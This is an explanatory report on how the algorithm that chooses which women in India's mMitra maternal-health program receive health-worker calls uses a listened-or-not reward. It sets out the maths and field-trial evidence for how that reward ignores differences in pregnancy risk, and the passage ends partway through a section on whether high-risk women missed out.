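# How a Listened-or-Not Reward Makes an Allocation Policy Ignore Differences in Risk

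## What is being allocated, and what is the algorithm rewarded for?

mMitra is a free telephone service in India that plays recorded health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. The nonprofit ARMMAN started it in 2013. Many of the women stop listening after a while, and ARMMAN's health workers phone some of them to encourage them to start again. There are too few workers to phone everyone, so in April 2022 ARMMAN began using an algorithm to choose whom they call each week. The algorithm earns one point for each woman who listened to her messages that week and no points for each woman who did not. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, call this a *homogeneous binary reward*: binary because it is 1 or 0, homogeneous because it is the same for every woman. A woman at high risk of complications adds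 one point when she listens, and so does a woman at low risk.

### The messages and the calls

A woman enrolled in mMitra gets a one- to two-minute message every week or two, in a language and at an hour she has chosen, from pregnancy until her child is a year old. ARMMAN's *mMITRA* page mentions nine attempts to deliver each message and a call centre for support. The messages follow the stage of the pregnancy and then the age of the baby. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) lists antenatal care, child care and family planning among the topics. Health workers sign women up in hospitals and on doorsteps, and record each woman's age, schooling, income bracket, number of children and stage of pregnancy, and who in the family owns the phone. About 90 percent of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma,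 Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a chapter reviewing five years of work on the algorithm.

Roughly 22 percent of the women drop out within three months. Others stay enrolled but hang up early. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), the first paper to propose this kind of algorithm for mMitra, reports that about 40 percent fail to get past 30 seconds in half of the messages they answer.

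The remedy is a service call, ARMMAN's term for a live phone call from a health worker. The worker explains why the messages matter and fixes practical problems, such as a wrong delivery date in the records or a time slot when the woman is never free. Women can also request a call by leaving a "missed call", and those requests do not go through the algorithm. The algorithm allocates the health workers' remaining time. Every woman keeps receiving the recorded messages, whether or not a health worker phones her.

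That time is scarce. *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gives a budget of 1,000 service calls a week while about 20,000 women enrolled each month, or roughly one call for every five new enrollees. In the first field test, described in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), workers made about 225 calls a week to a group of 7,668 women. The data that Jain and colleagues used had 71 calls a week for 2,127 eligible women. In the last two cases, about 3 percent of the group could get a call in a given week.

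### The restless bandit

The algorithm uses a restless bandit model, a variant of the multi-armed bandit problem, which is named after slot machines. In the classic problem, a planner faces several machines (arms), can play one at a time, and wants the largest total payout. Machines that aren't played stay as they were. The mathematician Peter Whittle dropped that assumption in the 1980s and called the result a restless bandit, because its arms change whether or not the planner plays them. This suits mMitra, where a woman may lose or regain interest without any phone call.

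Each woman is one arm, and every week she is in one of two states. She is in state 1, "engaging", if she listened to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds that week. Otherwise she is in state 0, "not engaging". A woman who hears 31 seconds of one message is therefore in the same state as a woman who hears every message to the end. ARMMAN's experts helped set the 30-second threshold, which is about half the length of an average message.

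Each week, the planner chooses for each woman either a service call from a health worker (action 1) or no call (action 0). $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that a woman in state $s$ this week will be in state $s'$ next week if the planner takes action $a$. Because there are only two states, listening and not listening, the model describes each woman completely with four numbers, which are her chances of listening next week with and without a call, when she listened this week and when she did not. In an invented example, a woman who did not listen this week has a 20 percent chance of listening next week without a call and a 50 percent chance with one. The *uplift* of the call is the increase in her chance of listening, here 30 percentage points.

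Nobody knows these four numbers for a woman who has just enrolled, so Mate and colleagues estimated them from 4,238 earlier participants. They sorted these participants into 40 clusters by how their listening changed from week to week when nobody phoned them, and pooled the records within each cluster. They then used a new woman's registration details to guess which cluster she belonged to. The deployed system, SAHELI, worked in much the same way with 20 clusters, and a later version trained its predictions directly to improve the resulting call list. Schooling and income therefore help the system predict how a woman's listening is likely to change, but they don't affect the reward it receives when she listens.

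Two pieces remain. The budget says that the planner may call at most $K$ of the $N$ women in any week:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \le K$$

And the reward for a woman in state $s$ is

$$R(s) = s$$

which is 1 if she listened and 0 if she did not. The planner's aim is to make the total reward, over all women and all future weeks, as large as possible. Later weeks count slightly less, through a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1. Jain and colleagues set it at 0.99 in their simulations, so that a week of listening a year from now is worth about 0.6 of a week of listening today. Discounting aside, the total is a count of the weeks in which women listened.

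### From the reward to a call list

Searching directly for the best possible calling plan is hopeless in practice. With 7,668 women in two possible states each, the group can be in $2^{7668}$ different conditions, a number with more than 2,300 digits, and an exact plan would need an instruction for each of them. Better mathematics does not seem likely to remove the difficulty. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, proved that the restless bandit problem is PSPACE-complete, even when nothing in it is random. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Computer scientists regard PSPACE-completeness as stronger evidence of difficulty than the better-known NP-hardness.

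Whittle got around the difficulty by relaxing the budget, as Niño-Mora (2023) explains in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*. The women's cases are linked because no more than $K$ of them can get a call in any one week, so calling one woman leaves fewer calls for the others. If the planner need only make $K$ calls a week *on average*, they can replace this limit with a penalty for each call, or equivalently a bonus for each call not made. Once the bonus is fixed, the planner can work out the best treatment of each woman separately.

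Whittle turned this payment into a score. Suppose the planner receives a subsidy $\lambda$ for every week it leaves a particular woman alone. If the subsidy is zero and a call would help her, calling is the better choice. As the subsidy grows, leaving her alone becomes more attractive, and at some level the two choices are equally good. That level is her *Whittle index*. If a call would not change her listening at all, her index is zero, since the planner needs no subsidy to skip her. A higher index means that the planner needs a larger subsidy to justify skipping her.

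In symbols, let $Q_\lambda(s,a)$ be the total reward the planner can expect from a woman in state $s$ if it takes action $a$ this week and acts as well as possible afterwards, with the subsidy included:

$$Q_\lambda(s,a) = \lambda\,\mathbf{1}_{a=0} + R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V_\lambda(s'), \qquad V_\lambda(s) = \max_a Q_\lambda(s,a)$$

The first term is the subsidy, which the planner collects only if it does not call. The second is this week's reward. The third is the value of where she is likely to be next week. The Whittle index is the smallest subsidy that makes the planner indifferent:

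$$W(s) = \inf\,\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s,0) = Q_\lambda(s,1)\}$$

Every week the system looks up each eligible woman's index for her current state, ranks the women by index, and sends the top $K$ names to the health workers. All women in a cluster share the same four probabilities, so 20 clusters with two states each need only 40 index values, which a small nonprofit can compute once and store.

The method assumes indexability, which means that as the subsidy rises, the set of states in which the planner prefers not to call only grows. Without this property, the index does not give a sensible ranking. The top-$K$ rule is also a heuristic, and in general not the best possible plan. Whittle conjectured that it comes close when the number of arms is very large, and later work proved this under certain conditions. ARMMAN also restricted who could be called and how often. SAHELI at first left at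 least three weeks between calls to the same woman, then twelve, because repeat calls worked less well, and by the time of Dasgupta and colleagues' study each woman could get only one call. Women who already listen a lot are not eligible, and SAHELI also skipped those who had heard nothing for six weeks, since their number was often wrong or out of service.

The reward, $R(s) = s$, explains why the algorithm would treat high-risk and low-risk women alike; none of these limits does. Even a perfect solution to the same problem would maximize the same count of listening weeks.

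### Why reward listening?

Rewarding listening was a sensible choice because it can be measured immediately and at no cost. The telecom provider records how long each automated call lasted, or why it failed, and passes this to ARMMAN's database, so the algorithm has a new value for every woman every week. Health is much harder to observe. To find out whether service calls changed what mothers did, interviewers phoned 3,024 women about three months after their expected delivery dates and completed 1,554 interviews. That is too slow for a system that has to produce a new call list every week.

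Rewarding listening also matches what ARMMAN asked for. Women were drifting away from the nonprofit's program, and Verma and colleagues, in their 2026 chapter, say the reward directly expresses the goal of long-term engagement. That goal seemed a good one because ARMMAN had earlier found that regular listeners took better care of themselves and their babies and had better health outcomes.

The third attraction of giving every woman the same reward of 1 for listening is that nobody has to decide whose listening matters more. With any other choice, somebody would have to set a number for each woman and defend it. Jain and colleagues think it impossible for a person to judge, among so many women, who most deserves a call. But weighting all women equally is also a judgment about whose listening matters, and the designers made it by default when they chose this reward.

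### A proxy, and what it leaves out

Researchers call a reward of this kind a *proxy*, a measured quantity that a system optimizes in place of the outcome its users care about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) explains that designers use proxies because their real preferences are complex and hard to write down exactly. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), *reward misspecification* occurs whenever a proxy fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective.

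Suppose one call list would get ten low-risk women to listen next week, and another would get nine high-risk women to listen. The homogeneous binary reward scores the first list higher, ten points to nine. If ARMMAN's staff would prefer the second, the reward is misspecified, even though it counts listeners accurately.

This reward differs from what ARMMAN wants in two ways. First, listening is only a means to better health. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give a small mathematical example of how rewarding a means can go wrong. An agent must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a valuable goal. If the designer gives even a modest reward for the intermediate state, the agent may stay there permanently and get the worst possible result under the true reward. This result depends on special features of the example, chiefly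 that the goal is hard to return to and the intermediate state is easy to stay in, and nobody has shown that mMitra has them. In their 2026 chapter, Verma and colleagues call listening a "strong proxy" for the health behavior it is meant to produce.

The other gap is between women. Even if every message heard does some good, it may do more good for some women than for others, and a reward of 1 for everyone doesn't reflect that difference. Jain and colleagues reported this gap in December 2024. They had learned from interviews with ARMMAN's staff that the algorithm gave women similar priority even when their risks of pregnancy complications were far apart. They found this counterintuitive, reasoning that lower-risk mothers have other resources and social networks to rely on, so getting them to listen matters much less.

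ARMMAN measures risk with a score from 0 to 3. A woman gets one point if her education is below a set level, one if her income is below a set level, and one if she does not own the phone. These factors are social rather than medical, but ARMMAN has found that the score correlates highly with eventual health outcomes. Before the complaint appeared in print, Verma and colleagues wrote in 2023 that ARMMAN wanted SAHELI to favor women with lower incomes and less education. The reward did not include this preference, so any extra calls those women received had to come from the predictions about their listening.

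## How does this reward become a priority list that ignores risk?

A woman's place on the call list depends on her Whittle index, which is calculated from her current state, her transition probabilities, the discount factor and the reward. In mMitra, the discount factor and the reward are the same for every woman. Two women in the same state with the same transition probabilities therefore get the same index, even if one finished school and owns her phone and the other has the highest possible risk score.

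Risk can still have an indirect effect, because the system predicts a new woman's cluster partly from the facts behind her risk score. In the field test that Mate and colleagues ran, 40 clusters and two states gave only 80 possible index values for 7,668 women, an average of about 96 women per value, so ties must have been common. If a tie falls at the cutoff, the planner can call the higher-risk women first without losing any predicted listening, but doing so doesn't increase the reward.

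Many programs instead rank people by their predicted risk. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that most automated decision systems in fields such as education, health care and criminal justice rest on models that predict risk. A school might use one to find the students most likely to drop out and help them first. The Whittle index ranks people by how much the help would change. This has an advantage, because a call that changes nothing is wasted, however great the woman's need. But in mMitra, the index measures that change only in extra weeks of listening.

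### Multiplying the reward multiplies the index

Suppose ARMMAN decided that one woman's listening was worth 3 points a week instead of 1. Her value weight, $w$, would be 3, her reward would be $wR(s)$, and her index would triple.

To see why, put the weight into the equation for $Q_\lambda$, which is one of the two Bellman equations that define the index:

$$Q_\lambda(s,a) = \lambda\,\mathbf{1}_{a=0} + wR(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V_\lambda(s')$$

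If the reward and the subsidy are both multiplied by $w$, so is the last term, because it consists of later rewards and subsidies. Calling her and not calling her are then both worth $w$ times as much as before. If the two choices were equally good at a subsidy of $\lambda$, they are now equally good at $w\lambda$, so the index changes from $W(s)$ to $wW(s)$. This holds for any positive weight $w$, any transition probabilities and any number of states.

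The same result follows from an equation that *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) derives for another purpose. The paper writes the index as the solution of a set of linear equations, with the transition probabilities on the left-hand side and only the rewards on the right, so doubling the rewards doubles the index.

Women's weights affect the call list only through their ratios. If every woman gets a weight of 3 instead of 1, every index triples and the list stays the same. Adding a fixed bonus to both of a woman's states also leaves the list unchanged, since the planner collects the bonus whether or not she listens. The reward affects her index only through how many more points the planner gets when she listens than when she doesn't.

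We can also think of a woman's weight as lowering the threshold for calling her. In Whittle's relaxed problem, as Niño-Mora sets it out, a single subsidy $\lambda$ applies to everyone, and it is optimal to call exactly those women whose index is at least $\lambda$. A woman with a weight of 3 therefore qualifies if her unweighted index is at least $\lambda/3$.

In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) call $R(s)=s$ the default reward and the resulting allocation the *default policy*. In their example, a person with a reward of $2s$ is more likely to receive help than a person with a reward of $s$. The scaling result implies that the first person has exactly twice the second's index if both have the same state and transition probabilities. It also supports a point in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), that decision-makers must write their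 priorities into the reward function if they want the policy to follow them. In mMitra's model, only the reward function can express a judgment that one woman's listening matters more than another's.

### A worked example

In a simple case, the index has a short formula, derived below from the Bellman equations rather than quoted from a paper.

Assume that a call raises a woman's chance of listening next week by the same amount, her uplift $d$, whether or not she is listening now. Let $r$ be her chance of listening next week without a call if she is listening now, minus that chance if she is not. A high $r$ means that her habits persist. If $r$ is zero, this week's listening doesn't affect next week's.

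Let $\Delta = V_\lambda(1) - V_\lambda(0)$ be the extra reward the planner can expect from her, now and in the future, if she is listening this week. A call adds $d$ to her chance of being a listener next week, so it is worth $\gamma d \Delta$. Skipping her is worth the subsidy, $\lambda$. The two choices are equally good when

$$\lambda = \gamma d \Delta$$

It remains to find $\Delta$. If she is listening, the planner earns $w$ this week. She is also more likely, by $r$, to be listening next week, when the advantage is again $\Delta$, discounted by $\gamma$. The better of the call and the subsidy is worth the same in both states, so it cancels out of the difference. This gives

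$$\Delta = w + \gamma r \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \frac{w}{1-\gamma r}$$

Substituting this into the first equation gives the index:

$$W = \frac{\gamma\, d\, w}{1-\gamma r}$$

Her risk of complications could enter the formula only through $w$, which the homogeneous binary reward sets to 1 for everyone, so the formula does not include her risk.

If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r = 0.5$, the denominator is 0.55. Getting a woman to listen for one week then counts as $1/0.55$, or about 1.8 weeks of listening, because the habit partly lasts. A call might have an uplift of 0.30 for a low-risk mother and 0.20 for a high-risk mother. With a weight of 1 for both, the low-risk mother's index is $0.9 \times 0.30 / 0.55 = 0.49$ and the high-risk mother's is 0.33, so if only one call is left, the low-risk mother gets it.

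If the high-risk mother has a value weight of 3, her index becomes 0.98 and she gets the call. Any weight above $0.30/0.20 = 1.5$ would be enough to change the order. At a weight of 1.5, the planner values two weeks of listening by the high-risk mother as much as three weeks by the low-risk mother.

Persistence can also change the order. If the high-risk mother's habits were more stable, with $r = 0.75$, her index would be 0.55 even with a weight of 1. She would be called first because the effect of a call, though smaller in the first week, would last longer.

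The formula can hold even when a woman's uplift differs between the two states. It is still exact for a woman who is not listening, with $d$ as her uplift in that state, provided a call would help her at least as much now as it would if she were listening. Women who are not listening matter most in practice. In the first week of Mate and colleagues' test, every call on the algorithm's list went to one of them.

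### Three ways uplift can vary with risk

The default policy can favor high-risk women, disfavor them or do neither, depending on how their uplift compares with everyone else's. The table keeps the low-risk mother at an uplift of 0.30 and an index of 0.49, and varies only the high-risk mother's uplift.

| Relation between uplift and risk | High-risk mother's uplift | Her index | Her priority |
|---|---|---|---|
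| Unrelated | 0.30 | 0.49 | Equal |
| Uplift falls with risk | 0.20 | 0.33 | Lower |
| Uplift rises with risk | 0.40 | 0.65 | Higher |

All three are plausible for mMitra. Uplift might fall with risk because one of the three risk points is for not owning the phone, and a health worker who reaches a husband or a mother-in-law may not change what the woman hears. It might rise with risk because better-off women may already listen more, and a woman who has an 85 percent chance of listening without a call can gain at most 15 percentage points from one.

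Evidence from other programs weakly suggests that uplift rises with risk. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, reanalyzed five randomized trials: grants to very poor households in India, job training, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. For each trial, they estimated how the treatment's benefit varied with how badly a person would have done without it. In most of the trials, people at higher risk tended to benefit more, but in the job training trial the estimated benefit was flat across risk levels. The estimates in all five trials had wide uncertainty, and there was very little statistically significant evidence of an upward trend.

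These trials are also an imperfect guide to mMitra because they measured risk and benefit on the same scale, such as income or pain. ARMMAN's risk score measures health risk, while the index uses uplift in listening, and a woman at high risk of complications can still be a reliable listener.

A small difference in uplift can greatly change who is called, because calls go only to the top $K$ women. If 1,000 low-risk women have an index of 0.49, 1,000 high-risk women have an index of 0.33, and there are 100 calls, all the calls go to low-risk women. Giving the high-risk women a weight of 1.4 doesn't change this, but a weight of 1.6 moves all the calls to them. In real groups, the index values overlap, so the switch would be less abrupt, but this sensitivity is one reason weights set by hand can have unintended effects.

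Comparing average uplift can also mislead. Suppose uplift averages 0.20 among both high-risk and low-risk women, but its standard deviation is 0.08 among low-risk women and 0.05 among high-risk women. If the groups are the same size, both distributions are bell-shaped, the women are otherwise alike, and there are enough calls for 3 percent of them, low-risk women get about nine in ten calls. This happens because calls go to the women with the highest uplift, and more of those women are in the group whose uplift varies more.

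A planner who cares strongly about the worst-off might ignore uplift and call the women at highest risk. Sharma and Wilder calculated how strong that preference would have to be. They gave people at higher risk a larger weight and looked for the point at which ranking by risk produced more weighted benefit than ranking by treatment effect. Where ranking by effect worked at all, someone at the 75th percentile of risk usually had to count at least 4.5 times as much as someone at the 25th for ranking by risk to do better. They did not test a value weight, which is less drastic because multiplying the index by $w$ takes both the uplift and the value of listening into account.

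### Equal priority and lower priority are different complaints

The claim that the default policy neglects high-risk women may mean either that it gives them the same priority as women who need help less, or that it gives them lower priority. Jain and colleagues complain that the algorithm gave mothers "similar priority", which fits the first meaning. But they also write that a large percentage of the women called had risk scores of 0 or 1, which sounds like a complaint that high-risk women got lower priority.

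The number of calls per eligible woman in each group shows whether high-risk women have lower priority. A group's share of the calls does not show this by itself, because the group may make up an equally large share of the eligible women. If 70 percent of the eligible women have scores of 0 or 1 and they receive 70 percent of the calls, they have the same chance of a call as the other eligible women.

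Equal priority and lower priority for high-risk women have different causes. The homogeneous binary reward is enough to explain equal priority if high-risk and low-risk women respond to calls in the same way, because listening earns the same reward in both groups. Lower priority also depends on the transition probabilities. Either high-risk women gain less from a call or keep the habit for less time, or the system has estimated their probabilities wrongly.

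The two cases also call for different remedies. If the high-risk woman has the same priority as the low-risk woman, any weight above 1 puts her first. If her priority is lower, the weight has to be large enough to make up the difference, and the program loses some listening. In the worked example, moving a call from the low-risk mother to the high-risk mother loses a third of the listening it would have produced. A defender of the default policy can fairly ask whether the health gain justifies that loss. This objection doesn't apply when priorities are equal, because moving the call loses no listening.

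*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) draws a related distinction between equality and equity. According to the paper, most earlier work on fairness in restless bandits aimed at equality, which it defines as giving every arm at least a minimum probability of being served. The paper pursues equity, meaning equal outcomes. A policy that gives every woman the same chance of a call meets the paper's definition of equality, and the equal-priority complaint is about such a policy.

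### What else the reward leaves out

A value weight restores information about who listened, which the binary reward omits. The reward also omits how much each woman heard and whether any of it was new to her.

A woman earns the full point by listening for 30 seconds, so the longer the message, the more of it she can miss. The papers disagree on the average length, with Mate and colleagues reporting one minute and Wang and colleagues reporting 115 seconds. At 115 seconds, she can miss almost three-quarters of the message.

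The content of the messages does not affect the reward either. Jain and colleagues note that the messages repeat, so the amount of distinct content a woman hears matters more than the number of calls she listens to. Yet a woman earns a point for listening whether she is hearing the advice for the first time or the fourth.

They considered a richer model that records whether each woman listened in each of the last three weeks. This gives eight states, from 000 for a woman who listened in none of those weeks to 111 for one who listened in all of them, with the most recent week last. The deployed model treats four of these states (000, 010, 100 and 110) as "not engaging". It therefore doesn't distinguish a woman who missed one week after two weeks of listening from a woman who missed all three.

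Value weights cannot repair these omissions, because they multiply a 0 or a 1 that already leaves out the details. The program would need more states or a finer measure of listening, and both have drawbacks. With a three-week memory, the system has to estimate 16 probabilities for each woman instead of four, and a ten-week memory gives each woman 1,024 possible states.

### Errors in the estimated uplift

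So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are correct, but the system has to estimate them. It has the least information about the one that matters most, the chance that a woman listens after a call. Verma, Verma and colleagues (2023) found in *Decision-Focused Evaluation* that more than 80 percent of the women in their data never received a service call, so there is no record of how those women respond to one.

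To fill the gap, the researchers assigned each of these women the average response of the women in her cluster who had been called, as Mate and colleagues had done to build their predictions. This method assumes that women who behave alike without a call will also respond alike to one. A few of Mate and colleagues' clusters had no usable data on called women, so that team filled in those values with a rule of thumb.

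If that assumption is wrong, the estimated uplift can be wrong for a rarely called group. Suppose that in one cluster a call raises listening by 0.30 for high-risk women and by 0.10 for low-risk women, but nine out of ten past calls went to low-risk women. The pooled estimate is 0.12. With the same $\gamma$ and $r$ as before, the high-risk women get an index of 0.20 instead of 0.49. They will probably not be called, so the records that could correct the estimate will not be collected.

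mMitra's predictions were open to this kind of feedback. The system tested in January 2022 learned from the April 2021 field test, and the one tested in May 2022 learned from the January test. In each case, an earlier version of the algorithm had chosen some of the women whose responses to calls were in the data. Nobody has shown that this worked against high-risk women in particular.

The errors appear to have been large. Verma, Verma and colleagues took the 200 women with the highest predicted indices in each of the three tests and compared their predicted ranks with the ranks implied by their actual behavior. On average the two differed by 44 percent of the length of the list in April 2021, 50 percent in January 2022 and 49 percent in May 2022. Names drawn at random would be off by about 50 percent. In the two later tests, the top of the list was hardly better than chance by this measure,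 and the calls did not significantly reduce the decline in listening. The comparison is rough, because the "actual" ranks also relied on borrowed probabilities.

Later versions of the system trained the predictions directly to produce a good call list. In a six-week trial described in Verma and colleagues' 2026 chapter, this reduced the decline in listening by 31 percent compared with no calls, while the older training method reduced it by 10 percent. Both methods used the same reward. The change in training also affected who was selected. When Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on past records, 13 percent of the women chosen by the older method had already given birth, against 2.8 percent with the newer one. They found no significant difference in income between the women each method chose.

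New value weights do not remove errors of this kind, because the weight multiplies the estimated uplift, including any error in it. In the example above, a weight of 2.5 would bring the high-risk women in that cluster back to 0.49. But the same weight would also apply to high-risk women in other clusters, where the estimate might be right or too high. A shared weight does not change the order among high-risk women in the same state, so any whom the system has ranked wrongly stay wrongly ranked. If the system has estimated a woman's uplift at zero, her index is zero at any weight.

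More data would help, but predicting who will benefit is hard even with data from randomized trials. Sharma and Wilder had five such trials, and their predictions clearly beat a ranking by risk in only one, the study of class sizes. For mMitra, the most direct remedy would be to set aside some calls each week for women chosen at random from the groups that are rarely called. That would reduce listening somewhat in the short run, since those calls would not go to the women at the top of the list.

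## Who was called in the Indian program?

The published evidence on who received service calls comes from field tests, an analysis of the deployed system and one set of records from 2021. It shows that the algorithm selected a narrow group of women and that, in some tests, more women kept listening when it chose whom to call than when no one was called. The evidence is much less clear on whether the algorithm passed over women at high risk. One analysis suggests that it did, while another finds that it favored poorer and less educated women, and both could be right.

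### The April 2021 field test

Mate and colleagues ran the first field test with 23,003 women who had enrolled between mid-February and mid-March 2021. They divided the women at random into three groups of about 7,668. In one group, the algorithm chose whom to call. In another, health workers called women in order of enrollment, a simple kind of rule that nonprofits often use. Women in the third group got a call from ARMMAN only if they asked for one. For seven weeks, workers made about 225 calls a week to each of the first two groups, without knowing which group a woman belonged to.

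The researchers measured the results in "engagement drops". For each woman and each week, they subtracted her state that week (1 if she was listening, 0 if she was not) from her state at the start of the test. A woman who was listening at the start adds one drop for every week she doesn't listen, and a woman who wasn't listening at the start subtracts one for every week she does. The total is the net loss of listening weeks, so the researchers judged the algorithm by the same quantity that its reward counts.

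After seven weeks, the group without calls had 1,944 drops. The algorithm's group had 622 fewer, and the group called in order of enrollment had 101 fewer. Each of the two called groups received roughly 1,575 calls, so each call added about 0.4 weeks of listening when the algorithm chose whom to call and 0.06 when workers called in order of enrollment.

| Comparison | Reduction in drops | p-value |
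|---|---|---|
| Algorithm against no calls | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Order of enrollment against no calls | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| Algorithm against order of enrollment | 28.3% | 0.098 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two policies were equally good. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05. The algorithm's advantage over making no calls meets that threshold, but its advantage over calling in order does not, and Mate and colleagues counted it as significant at the looser level of 0.1. So the evidence that the algorithm's choices were better than a simple queue is weaker than the evidence that they were better than making no calls.

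The test included 23,003 women but gave a less clear answer than its size might suggest. Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, give two reasons why tests like this are noisy. First, the researchers are testing a whole call list, so each group gives them only one observation, whereas each patient in a drug trial is a separate observation of the drug's effect. Second, most of the women would get no call under either policy, and their listening goes up and down for other reasons, which makes the policies harder to compare.

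Later results were mixed. The calls made no significant difference in two tests in 2022, which were also large, with 44,000 women in January and 15,000 in May, according to Verma and colleagues in *Decision-Focused Evaluation*. (That paper gives 125 calls a week for the April 2021 test, but only the figure of 225 fits Mate and colleagues' statement that a fifth of the group received a call.) The deployed system, SAHELI, did better. In *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs*, Verma, Singh and colleagues (2022) followed 5,000 women who had registered between February and April 2022 and found 30.5 percent fewer drops after three months than in a similar group that got no calls, but they give no significance test.

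### A narrow choice of clusters

In the first week of the April 2021 test, all the women on the algorithm's list came from four of the 40 clusters, and in the second week they came from seven. Calling in order of enrollment reached women from 20 clusters. All of the algorithm's first-week calls went to women who were not listening, compared with 64 percent of the calls made in order of enrollment.

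By week 7, 31.2 percent of the non-listeners whom the algorithm had picked in the first week were listening, against 13.7 percent of those called in order. This gap does not measure the effect of the calls alone, because the algorithm had picked women from clusters where a call was likely to succeed, and some of them might have come back without one. The comparison with the group that got no calls is a better guide, because that group was chosen at random.

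Women in the same cluster and state share an index, so the system works down the ranking one cluster at a time until the calls run out. This is why the list was so narrow. Sixty of the first week's calls went to non-listeners in a single cluster. If the calls run out partway through a cluster, the system chooses among its members at random.

For this reason, Mate and colleagues wanted to avoid a few giant clusters. They compared four ways of clustering their earlier participants. Clustering women by how their listening changed without calls gave an average error of 0.027 in the predicted probabilities, while the methods that formed clusters from registration details had errors above 0.22. The low error is to be expected, because the method forms its clusters from the same probabilities used to measure its error. Placing a new woman in the right cluster is harder. Verma and colleagues later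 compared the predictions for the April 2021 test with the women's behavior and found an average error of 0.38, although that figure also covers the chances of listening after a call.

SAHELI's developers similarly had to choose whether to place a new woman in one of their 20 clusters by her registration details, her first six weeks of listening, or both. The errors were close, at 0.40, 0.38 and 0.37 respectively. They chose registration details alone because this spread women more evenly across the clusters, which left fewer ties.

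In SAHELI, a woman's index depends only on what she told the health worker at registration and whether she listened in the past week, not on how long she has been a listener. It can favor poorer or richer women only through these inputs. If calls go to only a few clusters, they may therefore reach women from only a few social backgrounds. However, Mate and colleagues described the clusters that received calls by how likely a call was to succeed, not by income, schooling or risk.

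ARMMAN's rest period between calls, by contrast, tends to widen the list of women called. ARMMAN lengthened it to twelve weeks because, in pilot tests, a first call turned 30 percent of non-listeners into listeners, but a repeat call three weeks later did so for only 20 percent. The model represents the rest period with "sleeping states", extra states that a woman must pass through after a call before she can get another. Twelve weeks of rest would require 26 states, so the developers treated the rest period as permanent when they calculated the index. This cut the number of states to four and made the calculation 25 times faster, but the index therefore values each call as if the woman would never get another.

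While the women at the top of the list are resting, the workers call women further down. How much a woman's rank matters depends on how many women the workers can reach. In April 2021 they reached one in five over seven weeks, so a woman with a middling index would probably get no call. If they could reach most of the group, she might just get a call later.

### Better predictions, same reward

The next large trial tested the newer way of training the prediction model, called *decision-focused learning*. The older method, two-stage learning, adjusts the model until its predicted probabilities fit the past records, and only then calculates the indices. Decision-focused learning calculates the indices during training, uses them to make a call list, and estimates from past records how much listening that list would have produced. It then adjusts the model to raise that estimate.

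This kind of training requires calculating how a small change in a prediction would change the result, but a small change usually leaves a top-$K$ list unchanged. Wang and colleagues, who developed the method for restless bandits, therefore replaced the strict list with a soft one, in which each woman's probability of getting a call rises smoothly with her index.

In 2022, Verma, Mate and colleagues, in *Case Study*, tested the method on 9,000 women in three groups of 3,000. For six weeks, health workers made 300 calls a week to women chosen by decision-focused learning in one group and 300 to women chosen by two-stage learning in another. The third group got no calls. The researchers then followed all three groups for four more weeks. The group without calls had 1,765 engagement drops. Compared with that group, decision-focused learning prevented 560 drops (p = 0.024), the 31 percent reduction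 mentioned earlier, and two-stage learning prevented 181, or 10 percent (p = 0.48).

Both methods are designed to maximize the homogeneous binary reward, and decision-focused learning does so better. Verma and colleagues found that the new model was worse at predicting women's behavior in general, but slightly better for the women who belonged at the top of the list, judging by their later behavior. Of the women it ranked in the top $K$, 41 percent belonged there, compared with 22 percent for the older method.

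The trial paper compares the two call lists by predicted index but not by income, education or risk score, so it does not show whether the new method changed which kinds of women got calls. The three groups had the same mix of social backgrounds at the start, but that does not describe the women selected within each group. The closest evidence comes from past records, in which Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in income.

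A model that finds the most responsive women more reliably could in principle help or hurt high-risk women, because it will strengthen whatever relation exists between uplift and risk. A poor model produces a list closer to a random draw, which treats the two groups more equally by accident.

In 2025, Boehmer, Nair and colleagues reanalyzed this trial in *Evaluating Index-based Treatment Allocation in Underresourced Communities*. The original analysis had compared whole groups, including the women who got no call. The reanalysis compared the women who were called with the women in the no-call group whom the same policy would have picked. Over ten weeks, the researchers could not establish an average benefit for all 1,800 women on the two-stage list. For decision-focused learning, the lower end of the 95 percent range was around zero, but the benefit was statistically significant for the women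 selected in the early weeks.

This is what a good ranking should produce, since the women with the highest indices are called first, but timing probably explains part of it. A woman called in week 1 had nine more weeks in which to show an effect, compared with only four for a woman called in week 6. The trial also reached 60 percent of each group that received calls, far more than ARMMAN could normally manage, so its lists went much further down the ranking than usual.

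### Did high-risk women miss out?

The complaint about risk is based on ten weeks of records from Mumbai, which Jain and colleagues took from a 2021 deployment that used the homogeneous binary reward. The records covered 7,668 women, and removing frequent listeners, whom ARMMAN does not call, left 2,127. The algorithm's group in the April 2021 field test also had 7,668 women, so these may be the same women. But Jain and colleagues do not say so, and their 71 calls a week do not match the 225 in the field test.

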